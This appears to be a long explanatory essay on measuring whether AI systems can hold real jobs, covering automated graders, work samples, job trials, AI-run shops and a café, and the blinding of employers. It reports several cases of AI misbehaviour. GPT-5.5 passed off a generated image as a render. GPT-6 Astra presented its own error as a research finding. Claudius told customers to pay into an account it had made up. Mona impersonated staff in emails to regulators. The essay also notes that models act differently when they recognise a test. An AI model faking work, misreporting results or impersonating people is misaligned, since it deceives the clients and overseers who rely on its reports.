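Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its evaluators with an AI agent. The agent opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until its acceptance rate for four older systems roughly matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3 percent. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

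| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, used for adjustment | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, and the human evaluators accepted 15. The evaluators must therefore have rejected at least 28 of the 43, or about two-thirds.

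One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would build a 3D model of the room and use software to calculate a picture from it, called a render. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the render. The picture looked good on its own, so the grader had to open the model and examine its geometry to catch the fake. A client who sent the picture to a builder would have found out later and at greater cost.

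The Center for AI Safety says the AI judge misses the same flaws as the AI workers because grading this work requires the skill with professional software that the workers lack. The critic agent may have made this worse, because a worker that revises until an AI critic approves the work will tend to fix the flaws an AI can detect and leave those it can't, which a similar AI judge would also miss.

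The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it can help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last. But an employment test has a fixed pass mark, and a judge that is two or three times too generous could easily pass a system that employers would reject. Automated grading seems less risky for documents. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, though it did not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

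### Working code and acceptable code

This problem seems solvable in software, because one program can test another. The common benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real fault from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its repair. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the people who maintain such projects would accept repairs that pass. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed nearly 300 AI-written changes. They would not have merged about half of the passing changes into their projects' shared code.

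The maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human repairs, which the projects had already merged, and METR allowed for this in its estimate of one half. The maintainers rejected some changes for untidy code, which matters to anyone who has to maintain it for years, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the fault properly. The models came from 2024 and 2025, so the proportion may be different now. Unlike human contributors, the models also could not respond to the maintainers' comments and try again.

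A study by Upwork suggests how much such comments can help. In 2025, the company tested AI agents on 322 jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do, choosing jobs that were simple and clearly described. Experienced freelancers broke each job down into acceptance criteria, graded the agents' work against them and explained what was wrong. With that feedback, completion rates rose by as much as 70 percent in relative terms. A rise from 30 to 51 percent of jobs, for example, would be a 70 percent increase.

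### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI runs many benchmarks, but it has also tested models on its own employees' work, partly because it doubts that benchmarks show how well AI can do real jobs. In a February article, senior researcher Anson Ho noted that models had caught up with human experts on GDPval soon after its release, while AI's effect on the economy remained small. Ho attributed this gap to the need for tests that are quick to run and easy to grade, which favours tidy tasks. Ho instead chose three tasks from Epoch's ordinary work, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI to do each one, and judged whether the result was good enough to use.

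AI did not satisfactorily complete any of the three tasks Ho tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable numbers. The page worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied, but after two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to start again from scratch. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, a dull job that takes Ho about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text. Another copied it into the newsletter but invented the footnotes. Ho guessed that AI would have an even chance of managing the web page by late 2027, the transfer by mid-2028 and the article by about the end of 2028.

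Epoch ran a larger version in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each of the six models received a workspace, its own Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt per task and no human help.

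Epoch graded the results against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

That is still a failure by Epoch's standard, because someone would have had to reject or revise the work on every one of those tasks. It also doesn't mean the models were 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since the items they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the length limit on their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported this as an important finding about the models instead of its own mistake. A report like that could meet most of a rubric's items,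 such as a clear question, working code and correct arithmetic, and still be worse than useless to someone who believed it.

A model can have a high rubric score but a very low pass rate. Suppose a task has 20 items, all essential, and a model meets each one with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is *p*²⁰. At 65 percent per item, that is about 1 in 5,500. At 90 percent, it is 12 percent, and the model would need almost 97 percent per item to pass half the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so actual pass rates would be higher, but they would still fall below the rubric scores. In a benchmark of tax work by Surge AI, another company that sells data to AI developers, an attempt must earn at least 95 percent of the rubric to pass. The strongest model passed only 10.8 percent of its attempts, according to Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md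 Agents*.

The calculation also suggests that progress could look sudden to an employer. If a model's chance of passing each rubric item rose from 90 to 97 percent, its average rubric score would rise only slightly, but it would go from failing most tasks to passing about half.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed this task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. This is about as strong as work-sample evidence gets, because the employer acted on the result. But removing the task makes the average score harder to interpret. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI learns to do, the score could stay near 65 percent while models take over more of the work.

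Fable 5.1 did worse when the chart needed judgement. Despite having many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered graphic, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple one. In general, the models were good at programming and data analysis but weaker at learning a style from examples or deciding which experiment would be informative.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although those two were at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark scores.

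The employee standard may be a little harsh for a first attempt. Ho said colleagues usually give him plenty of comments on a draft, so an employee's first version might not score 100 percent either. The 11 tasks also come from one research organisation, so they provide little evidence about work in a hospital's billing office or a travel agency. But other employers could copy the method fairly easily, since they already know what they expect from their own staff.

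### What work samples leave out

In GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the system receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. A freelancer with a vague brief would normally ask the client about it before starting a job that could take 29 hours. The system can't ask, so these benchmarks had to use briefs that are clear without further explanation. The Remote Labor Index also excludes any project that requires talking to the client, which rules out tutoring and customer service.

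This omission can make a system look better or worse than it is. A system that never asks questions is not penalized when every answer is already in the files, though it might be a poor employee. A system that would have asked a good question or made good use of a correction has no chance to show it. Upwork's results suggest that a correction can help a lot, but Ho's 40 comments were not enough to fix the article.

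The samples also contain very little of a company's own knowledge. A worker's decisions depend on the firm's policies and strategy, and on who has to approve what. Brand and Burnham point out that the designers removed confidential information from the data, which may have made it simpler. The hypothetical bookkeeper described earlier failed because nobody mentioned an old agreement about certain sales. A designer who turned that tax return into a work sample would probably either include the agreement or leave out those sales, since the task would otherwise seem unfair. Epoch's test goes further than most by giving each model the context a new employee would have, but the model still has no colleagues to ask.

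Brand and Burnham expect that high scores on the three benchmarks would change office jobs much as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. If a system scored 100 percent on such a sample of work, an employer might buy it for every employee and still have no reason to lay anyone off.

Some newer samples do test whether a system notices things that nobody asked about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), the tax benchmark mentioned above, has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, in which instructions are incomplete and records conflict. In one assignment, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. One agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't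 mention that she would lose the tax break around the end of August 2027, because she must have lived in the condo for two of the five years before the sale.

A grader can mark the agent down for leaving out the deadline. But the assignment ends when the agent submits its answer, while an accountant remains responsible for Anna after that point. If a buyer pulled out in the spring of 2027, her accountant would have several months to remember the deadline and call her.

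## Running a job trial

Unlike a work sample, a job trial shows the employer how a worker does after the first piece of work. Most new employees are slow at first because they are still learning how the firm does things, and a trial shows how quickly they improve. Improving may be harder for a language model, because ordinary use doesn't usually change the model itself, so it has to write down what it learns and find the notes later.

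Trials also involve interruptions and other people. A bookkeeper may be halfway through the month's invoices when the owner asks for a cash forecast by noon, and may need receipts from a salesman who ignores emails. The bookkeeper has to decide what can wait and when to bother the owner.

Errors can also accumulate. Suppose the bookkeeper credits a $2,000 payment to the wrong customer in the first week. That would be one mistake in a work sample, but in a trial the firm sends a reminder to a customer who has already paid, fails to collect $2,000 from another, and starts the next month with wrong balances. A careful bookkeeper might notice and fix the error, and a work sample would not show that either.

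### Designing the trial

The tester should first decide how to introduce the AI system to the job. The fairest rule is to give it the same handbook, introductions and explanations as any new employee. Much of this normally happens in conversation, so somebody may have to record it. If the developer also spends weeks adapting software to this one firm, the trial partly measures the developer's work. The tester should then report the hours and cost of that work.

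The worker also needs the same access as a person in the job, including the power to do damage. If the owner approves every payment, the bookkeeper can't send $40,000 to a fraudster, so three months without such a loss is little evidence of how the bookkeeper would handle payments alone. A tester who finds full access too risky can cap payments, as many firms do for new staff.

Supervisors should give the AI system as much feedback as they would give a person, but shouldn't quietly finish its work. The tester's log of human help should include the minutes supervisors spend on corrections each week. With a good employee, this time falls as the weeks pass. If it is as high in the twelfth week as in the second, the system needs permanent supervision, even if the finished work looks fine.

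Ideally, a human worker would do the same job alongside the AI system, with the same onboarding and a randomly assigned half of the tasks. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a bad result was due to the AI system or to an impossible job. One human is a poor standard because people differ a lot, so a tester with enough money would repeat the trial in several firms.

The trial should also last at least as long as the job's normal cycle, which for a bookkeeper includes the end of a month and a quarterly tax return. But some of what an employer wants to know takes much longer to appear.

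### Typical and maximum performance

People can work unusually hard for an afternoon, so psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what a worker can do with full effort for a short time, from *typical performance*, what the worker does day to day.

*Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) compared the maximum and typical speeds of 1,370 supermarket cashiers. To measure maximum speed, the researchers asked cashiers to ring up a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. They took typical speed from electronic records of ordinary shifts. The two speeds correlated at only about .14 among new hires and .32 among experienced cashiers. At a correlation of .14, a cashier in the faster half on the test has about a 54 percent chance of being in the faster half on an ordinary day, compared with 50 percent if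 the two speeds were unrelated.

Motivation partly explains the gap. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson had 138 people search for information on the internet under typical and maximum-performance conditions. The participants put in more effort and sustained it better under maximum-performance conditions. When everyone is trying hard, a test can't distinguish people who always work like that from people who rarely do. The size of the gap depends on the task and on how researchers measure performance, so the cashiers' figures may not apply to bookkeeping. Still, employers need to know how people work on ordinary days, which hiring tests rarely show.

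Like human workers, AI systems have something like typical and maximum performance. Developers often publish scores from a model's highest reasoning setting, or select the best of several attempts, as Anthropic did on its test for performance engineers. An employer who pays for every hour of the model's work might choose a cheaper setup, so the trial should use the settings the employer would pay for every day. It should also use one model throughout. If the developer replaces the model halfway through a three-month trial, the employer gets only six weeks of evidence about each model.

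### What happens after probation

Workers can't keep up maximum effort for a three-month trial, but they still have a reason to behave well during it. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, studied 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for office jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. They had no protection against being fired for their first twelve weeks. Once they gained it, their absences rose significantly, particularly among the men. In the 2001 working paper, Ichino and Riphahn reported that days absent per week more than doubled.

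New employees might take more days off for other reasons, such as gradually learning from colleagues how much absence the bank tolerated. Ichino and Riphahn point out that this would produce a smooth rise, whereas absences jumped when job protection began, so protection is the likely cause. The jump might be smaller in the United States, where many employers can dismiss people at almost any time.

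Twelve weeks is about the length of the longer trial that Mann suggested. If the bank had judged its new staff at that point, it would have missed all of the later increase. Workers who know they are on trial probably behave better than they will later. An AI system takes no sick days and may not care about keeping the job, but AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so the same caution applies.

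The bank's experience also matters for the human comparison. If the human bookkeeper knows that the job depends on the next three months, the AI system has to match someone on their best behaviour, which may be a higher standard than the firm's established staff meet. A tester could include the established staff's records as a second comparison, though those staff have had years to learn the job.

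### Rare failures

Some errors are so costly that one outweighs months of good work. Suppose a worker makes a disastrous error, such as paying a large fraudulent invoice, once in every 1,000 tasks on average. If each task carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of getting through *n* tasks without a disaster is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A worker who does 15 tasks a day completes about 900 in a three-month trial. If the worker has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each task, the chance of finishing the trial with a clean record, and so looking perfectly safe, is .999⁹⁰⁰, or 41 percent.

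An employer instead knows the record and has to estimate the risk. The usual approach is to find the highest risk that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to .05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*.

| Trial length at 15 tasks a day | Tasks | Chance of no disaster if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
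| One month | 300 | 74% | 1 in 100 |
| Three months | 900 | 41% | 1 in 300 |
| Ten months | 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |

A worker who causes a disaster every 300 tasks, or about once a month at this pace, could therefore get through three months without one if they were lucky, though not extraordinarily so.

Employers accept this uncertainty with people partly because one bookkeeper can ruin only one firm's books. A successful AI system might be copied into thousands of jobs. If 5,000 copies each did 15 tasks a day, they would do 75,000 tasks in total, and a disastrous error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks would mean 75 such errors a day.

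Five thousand human bookkeepers with the same error rate would make as many errors as 5,000 copies of an AI system, but they would differ from one another, and their employers would have assessed each of them separately. If one trial decides all 5,000 posts and misses a weakness, every copy has it. A change to a tax form could then cause the same error in thousands of firms on the same morning.

The length of the trial should therefore depend on how many tasks all the copies will do. To be 95 percent confident that 5,000 copies would average no more than one disaster a day between them, a tester would need about 225,000 tasks without a disaster, which is three times the 75,000 tasks the copies would do in a day. One bookkeeper would take 60 years to do that many, but 250 copies in different firms could do it in three months. They would still miss anything that happens only at the end of the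 tax year.

A quicker method is to plant rare situations in the trial, such as by sending the worker a fake invoice every week. This shows whether the worker pays fake invoices, but covers only the disasters the tester thought of.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

The closest AI equivalents of a job trial are small businesses that language models have run with help from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents. The businesses were experiments from the start, and the people in charge knew that the manager was an AI. But the businesses ran for weeks or months with real customers and money.

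The best-documented trial was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in 2025. Claudius chose what to stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

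The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. A work sample of that task alone would have made it look competent. But for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The biggest loss came from buying metal cubes, a joke among the staff, and selling them for less than it had paid.

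Claudius also did not reliably learn from corrections. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", though it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

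Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) similarly called the company's agents, which were running real vending machines, "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

The shop did much better in a second phase, described in a December follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and sold from machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. As with the Remote Labor Index, the models and the set-up had changed together. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, an instruction many employers would give a new shopkeeper on the first day.

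Anthropic still judged Claudius "not quite" ready for other workplaces. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, but they also had to rescue it from bad decisions. It was ready to agree on a price in advance for a large amount of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius could not make purchases without a human check, so the trial doesn't show what it would have bought on its own.

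Many of the customers were also trying to trick it for fun. An ordinary shopkeeper meets fewer people like that, but a system with thousands of copies would attract many real fraudsters.

The second phase also provides some evidence about copies of the same model working together. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to stop it from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also missed the problem with the onion contract. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thought explained why they shared many blind spots. A second human manager would at least have had different ones. After the first phase, Anthropic had warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

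### A store and a café

By April 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, though the founders thought that unlikely.

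After five months, only $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to news reports quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and he had to order a soda from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter.

Luna's handling of one employee shows the kind of failure that takes months to appear. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but did not consider dismissal until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and judge whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.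 Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Anyone scoring this as a trial should count the reminder as human help. A work sample would probably have included the policy in the materials given to Luna.

Memory also caused trouble at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in mid-April with Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona arranged the electricity and internet and got a permit for outdoor seating. Fortune (2026) reported that it also advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. But it ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee quoted in Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, explained that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and that Mona forgot old orders when they dropped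 out of that text. Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to an Andon Labs post quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

The café's sales show how much the length of a trial can matter. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, after two weeks, but also that Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. By about mid-May, total sales were just over $5,700, and less than $5,000 of the roughly $21,000 budget remained. Daily Sabah noted that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so a loss at that stage was not damning, and that many customers found the idea amusing, which probably helped early sales. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a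 profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

These losses are weaker evidence against the AI managers than they seem, because Andon Labs didn't give a human manager the same budget and a similar site. Many new shops and cafés run by people fail, and with ten customers a day, a human manager's salary would have exceeded the takings. The forgotten policy and the repeated orders are better evidence, because a competent manager would avoid those mistakes even in a bad location.

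Neither business has had to make a real decision about whether to keep its AI. The Next Web reports that Andon Labs never expected the San Francisco store to make a profit, and the company learns something from every failure. An owner who depended on the income would probably have replaced Luna by now. The store's clerk, Felix Carson, says it is almost as if he runs the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist", but he also calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off.

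## Keeping the employer from knowing that the worker is an AI

The employer in Mann's test believes that the worker is a person, whereas Andon Labs knew from the start that AI agents were running its shop and café. Concealing the AI is meant to remove prejudice in both directions. A manager who distrusts machines might end a good bookkeeper's contract on learning that it is software, while an enthusiast might forgive errors that would get a person fired. Such concealment is a form of *blinding*, because the people who judge the work don't know whether a human or an AI did it. Drug trials use dummy pills for the same purpose. Blinding the employer takes a lot of work and may involve deceiving people, so a tester should know how much difference it makes.

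### How an AI label changes ratings

The cleanest experiments show people identical work and vary only what they are told about its origin. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

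The effect size was *d* = −0.31, meaning that the average rating was 0.31 standard deviations lower with the AI label. If an employer set the pass mark so that half of all human workers passed, only about 38 percent of equally good workers with the AI label would pass at that penalty.

A similar experiment at Microsoft found no detectable penalty. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 engineers to each review four pieces of code, randomly labeled with the author's rank and use of AI. The AI label changed the author's perceived competence by −0.07, too little to distinguish from zero. It also had no detectable effect on how likely reviewers were to recommend the author for a job.

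Familiarity with AI probably explains much of the difference. Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8 percent) used AI to write code themselves. In the earlier experiment, according to Butler and colleagues, the penalty was −0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only −0.02 among those who had. But some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label, which was in a short message accompanying the code. The researchers did not ask whether they had noticed it.

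The same engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label gave the author a junior title. A tester who hides which worker is the AI would therefore still bias the comparison by calling the AI a "junior bookkeeper" and the human an "accountant".

Results for other kinds of work are also mixed. In a translation experiment, *Human or machine*, texts labelled as AI translations scored an average of 12.35 out of 15, compared with 13.67 for texts labelled as human (*d* = −0.65). Participants also revised the texts labelled as AI more. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written political messages changed people's views about as much with an AI label as with a human one.

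*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average penalty for AI (an effect of −0.21). The detailed results, in *Descriptive Statistics*, show that the penalty shrank from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in later studies, up to 2023. In the later studies, people's judgements of AI showed essentially no penalty (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still did. An employer could therefore judge an AI's work to be as good as a person's and still prefer to keep the person. However, the participants were consumers, not employers, and only 21 of the 440 results came from real settings.

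For a tester, the spread of these effects matters more than the average. The meta-analysis predicts that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −1.20 to +0.78. If half of human workers pass a test, AI systems that do equally good work could have a pass rate from 12 to 78 percent, depending on the setting, so a tester can't fix this by adding the same correction to every AI system's rating.

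The experiments at Microsoft and with the 1,026 engineers also concern a person who used AI as a tool, whereas in an employment test the AI is the worker. The penalty seems larger when the AI is the worker. In the meta-analysis, it was −0.28 for highly autonomous AI and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. The lack of a penalty at Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that an employer would judge an AI bookkeeper fairly.

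Some evidence suggests a bias in favour of AI. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that reviewers of software projects expressed fewer negative emotions about contributions from AI agents than about human ones, although the agents' code was nearly twice as redundant. The study did not compare reactions to identical code, so reviewers may have had other reasons to be kinder. They may also have missed the redundancy because the code worked.

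Replacing the supervisor with an AI judge would not remove the need for blinding. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing literary passages chose the AI's version 47.8 percent of the time with correct labels and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped. AI judges chose it 29.8 percent of the time with correct labels. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers did not mark a research paper down when told that AI had assisted with it, but all of them rated the same paper lower when told that AI had done all the work.

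### What concealment costs

An AI system that works in its usual way is easy to recognise. It may reconcile a month of bank transactions in four minutes, answer an email at 3 a.m., never take sick leave and write in a recognisable style. An employer who asks for identity documents or a weekly video call will find out even sooner.

The tester must therefore slow the system down or disguise it. In 2016, the Georgia Institute of Technology used a program called Jill Watson to answer students' questions in an online course. The program checked for new questions every 15 minutes between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., partly to mimic the working hours of human teaching assistants (Goel and Polepeddi, *Jill Watson*, 2018). Questions posted at midnight therefore waited until morning, though the program could have answered them immediately.

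Delaying work to seem human makes the system less useful than the one an employer could buy. For example, if the owner of a small firm needs a cash forecast by noon, an AI bookkeeper that could deliver it at 9:05 but waits until 11:30 is worse than one that sends it right away.

Hiding that the worker is an AI also means the test measures how well a system passes as human, as well as how well it does the job. One system might fail because it does poor work and another because it is bad at small talk or admits to being an AI when the owner asks, but the retention decision would be the same for both. A developer who wanted to pass would have good reason to spend months on convincing excuses for missing video calls, which are of no use to an employer. Ng's proposal to judge the work instead of the system's ability to fool people avoids this problem.

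### The case for telling the employer

If AI systems take many jobs, most employers will presumably know that they are hiring AI. An owner who would keep an AI bookkeeper only while believing it was human won't buy the software. A trial meant to predict the economic effects of AI therefore needs to measure employers' prejudice too. Telling the employer also lets the system work at full speed and avoids the need to lie.

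The main objection to an open trial is that people manage a known AI differently, so the trial doesn't show how the AI would do in a job designed for a person. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, and gave each pair 40 minutes to create advertisements. They told participants which kind of partner they had only afterwards. People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages, a higher share of which were about the task, and made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves.

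Among people with an AI partner, those who recognised it as an AI sent more messages, and more messages about the task, than those who did not. Recognition was not random, so it may not have caused the difference, and very few people failed to recognise the AI. But the result suggests that a supervisor who is told the worker is an AI could give more instructions and closer direction, which would count as extra human help in an employment test.

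Managing an AI like a person could also put it at a disadvantage. In the same experiment, friendly conversation was associated with higher output in pairs of humans, while task-focused messages were associated with better advertisements in human-AI pairs. A supervisor who doesn't know the worker is an AI could spend time on small talk that would otherwise go to explaining a task such as a tax return.

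As a compromise, a tester could tell the supervisor that the worker is an AI but not tell the people who rate the finished work. The raters would receive the AI's monthly accounts mixed in with those of human bookkeepers, without names or delivery times. This would keep prejudice out of their ratings, but only the supervisor could judge whether the AI asked sensible questions or was pleasant to deal with, and that judgement could still be prejudiced.

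### Georgia Tech's hidden teaching assistant

Jill Watson was an early example of a program that worked alongside people without its users knowing it was a program. Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016) describes how Ashok Goel, a computer scientist, added it to the eight human assistants on an AI course where roughly 300 students posted about 10,000 messages a term. It was essentially a memory of old questions and answers. It tried to match each new question to a category and answered only if its confidence was at least 97 percent.

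Goel did not tell the students that Jill was an AI until 26 April, near the end of the term. One student had wondered publicly in February whether Jill was a computer, because a course on AI seemed a likely place to find one. The other students reacted positively, and one said the news had blown their mind.

The Jill Watson case shows that a program can pass for a colleague for several months if people see only short written answers to routine questions. It shows much less about employment. Human assistants checked and posted the program's answers until March, so it worked unsupervised for only about a month. It answered only a small percentage of the questions, though nearly always correctly. Goel, acting as the employer rather than the students, decided whether to keep the program, and he had helped to build it.

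The following autumn, Goel told about 400 students at the start of the course that some of their assistants might be computers. Georgia Tech's *Jill Watson, Round Three* (2017) reports that 14 of the 15 assistants used pseudonyms, including two programs called Stacy Sisko and Ian Braun. Stacy welcomed students and wrote weekly summaries, and Ian answered routine questions. At the end of term, slightly more than half the students identified Stacy as a computer, but only 16 percent identified Ian. More than 10 percent mistook two of the human assistants for computers.

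Knowing that there might be machines seems to have changed the students' behaviour. Goel said that some may have tried to outsmart Ian by asking questions in new ways, and that Ian answered fewer questions than he had expected. But Goel and Polepeddi later reported that Ian answered a larger share of routine questions than Jill had in the spring, so it is unclear whether the students' suspicion hurt Ian's performance.

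### Remote workers who depended on Claude

In the second case, the employers did not know. North Korea's government earns money by placing people in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse* (2025) reported in August that some of these workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American companies. The fuller report by Anthropic (2025) describes workers who seemed unable to write code, fix errors or even send professional messages without Claude's help, yet delivered work that satisfied their employers. About 80 percent of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Most of it concerned programming, especially the visible parts of websites and apps.

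This resembles a positive result on Mann's test, because employers who believed they had hired a skilled engineer were content with work that came largely from an AI. Their satisfaction is some of the best evidence that Claude's output was good enough for parts of these jobs in 2025, in real companies where colleagues reviewed the code and asked for changes.

But each of these workers still needed a person to understand what the manager wanted well enough to ask Claude for it, decide which answer to use and deal with colleagues. In the test, Claude would have to do all of that by itself. In the terms of the earlier bookkeeping example, these trials included a lot of unlogged human help, even though the helper had little technical skill.

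The evidence about the workers' ability and the employers' satisfaction is also indirect. Anthropic inferred the workers' dependence from their conversations with Claude, and people don't usually ask for help with things they can do alone. Anthropic published no performance ratings and did not report how many workers lost their jobs because of poor work. Those who kept their jobs longest probably used Claude the most, so successful cases may be overrepresented.

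The case also shows that a decision to retain or dismiss a worker may not reflect the quality of Claude's work. A company that discovered the fraud would have to dismiss the worker however good the code was, because paying the worker could break sanctions.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

A tester can't assume that supervisors remained ignorant just because nobody told them. The usual check is to ask them at the end what they think the worker was. Subtracting the wrong guesses from the correct ones and dividing by the total number of people asked gives a *blinding index*:

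index = (correct − wrong) / all

If 60 of 100 supervisors guess correctly, 20 guess wrongly and 20 are undecided, the index is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.40. A value of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly. A value of 0 means equal numbers guessed correctly and wrongly, as you would expect if everyone tossed a coin.

The tester should calculate the index separately for supervisors of AI systems and supervisors of people. A supervisor who assumes that every worker is human will always be right about the people and wrong about the AI systems. Combining the two groups could hide this pattern.

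The table includes two real examples. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* also showed people an AI-generated political message without a label and asked them who had written it. The other is the advertising experiment by Ju and Aral.

| Who or what people judged | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical supervisors | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
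| AI-written political message | 31% | 39% | 30% | −0.08 |
| AI partner in the advertising experiment | 94.5% | 5.5% | Not counted separately | 0.89 |
| Human partner in the advertising experiment | 57.4% | 42.6% | Not counted separately | 0.15 |

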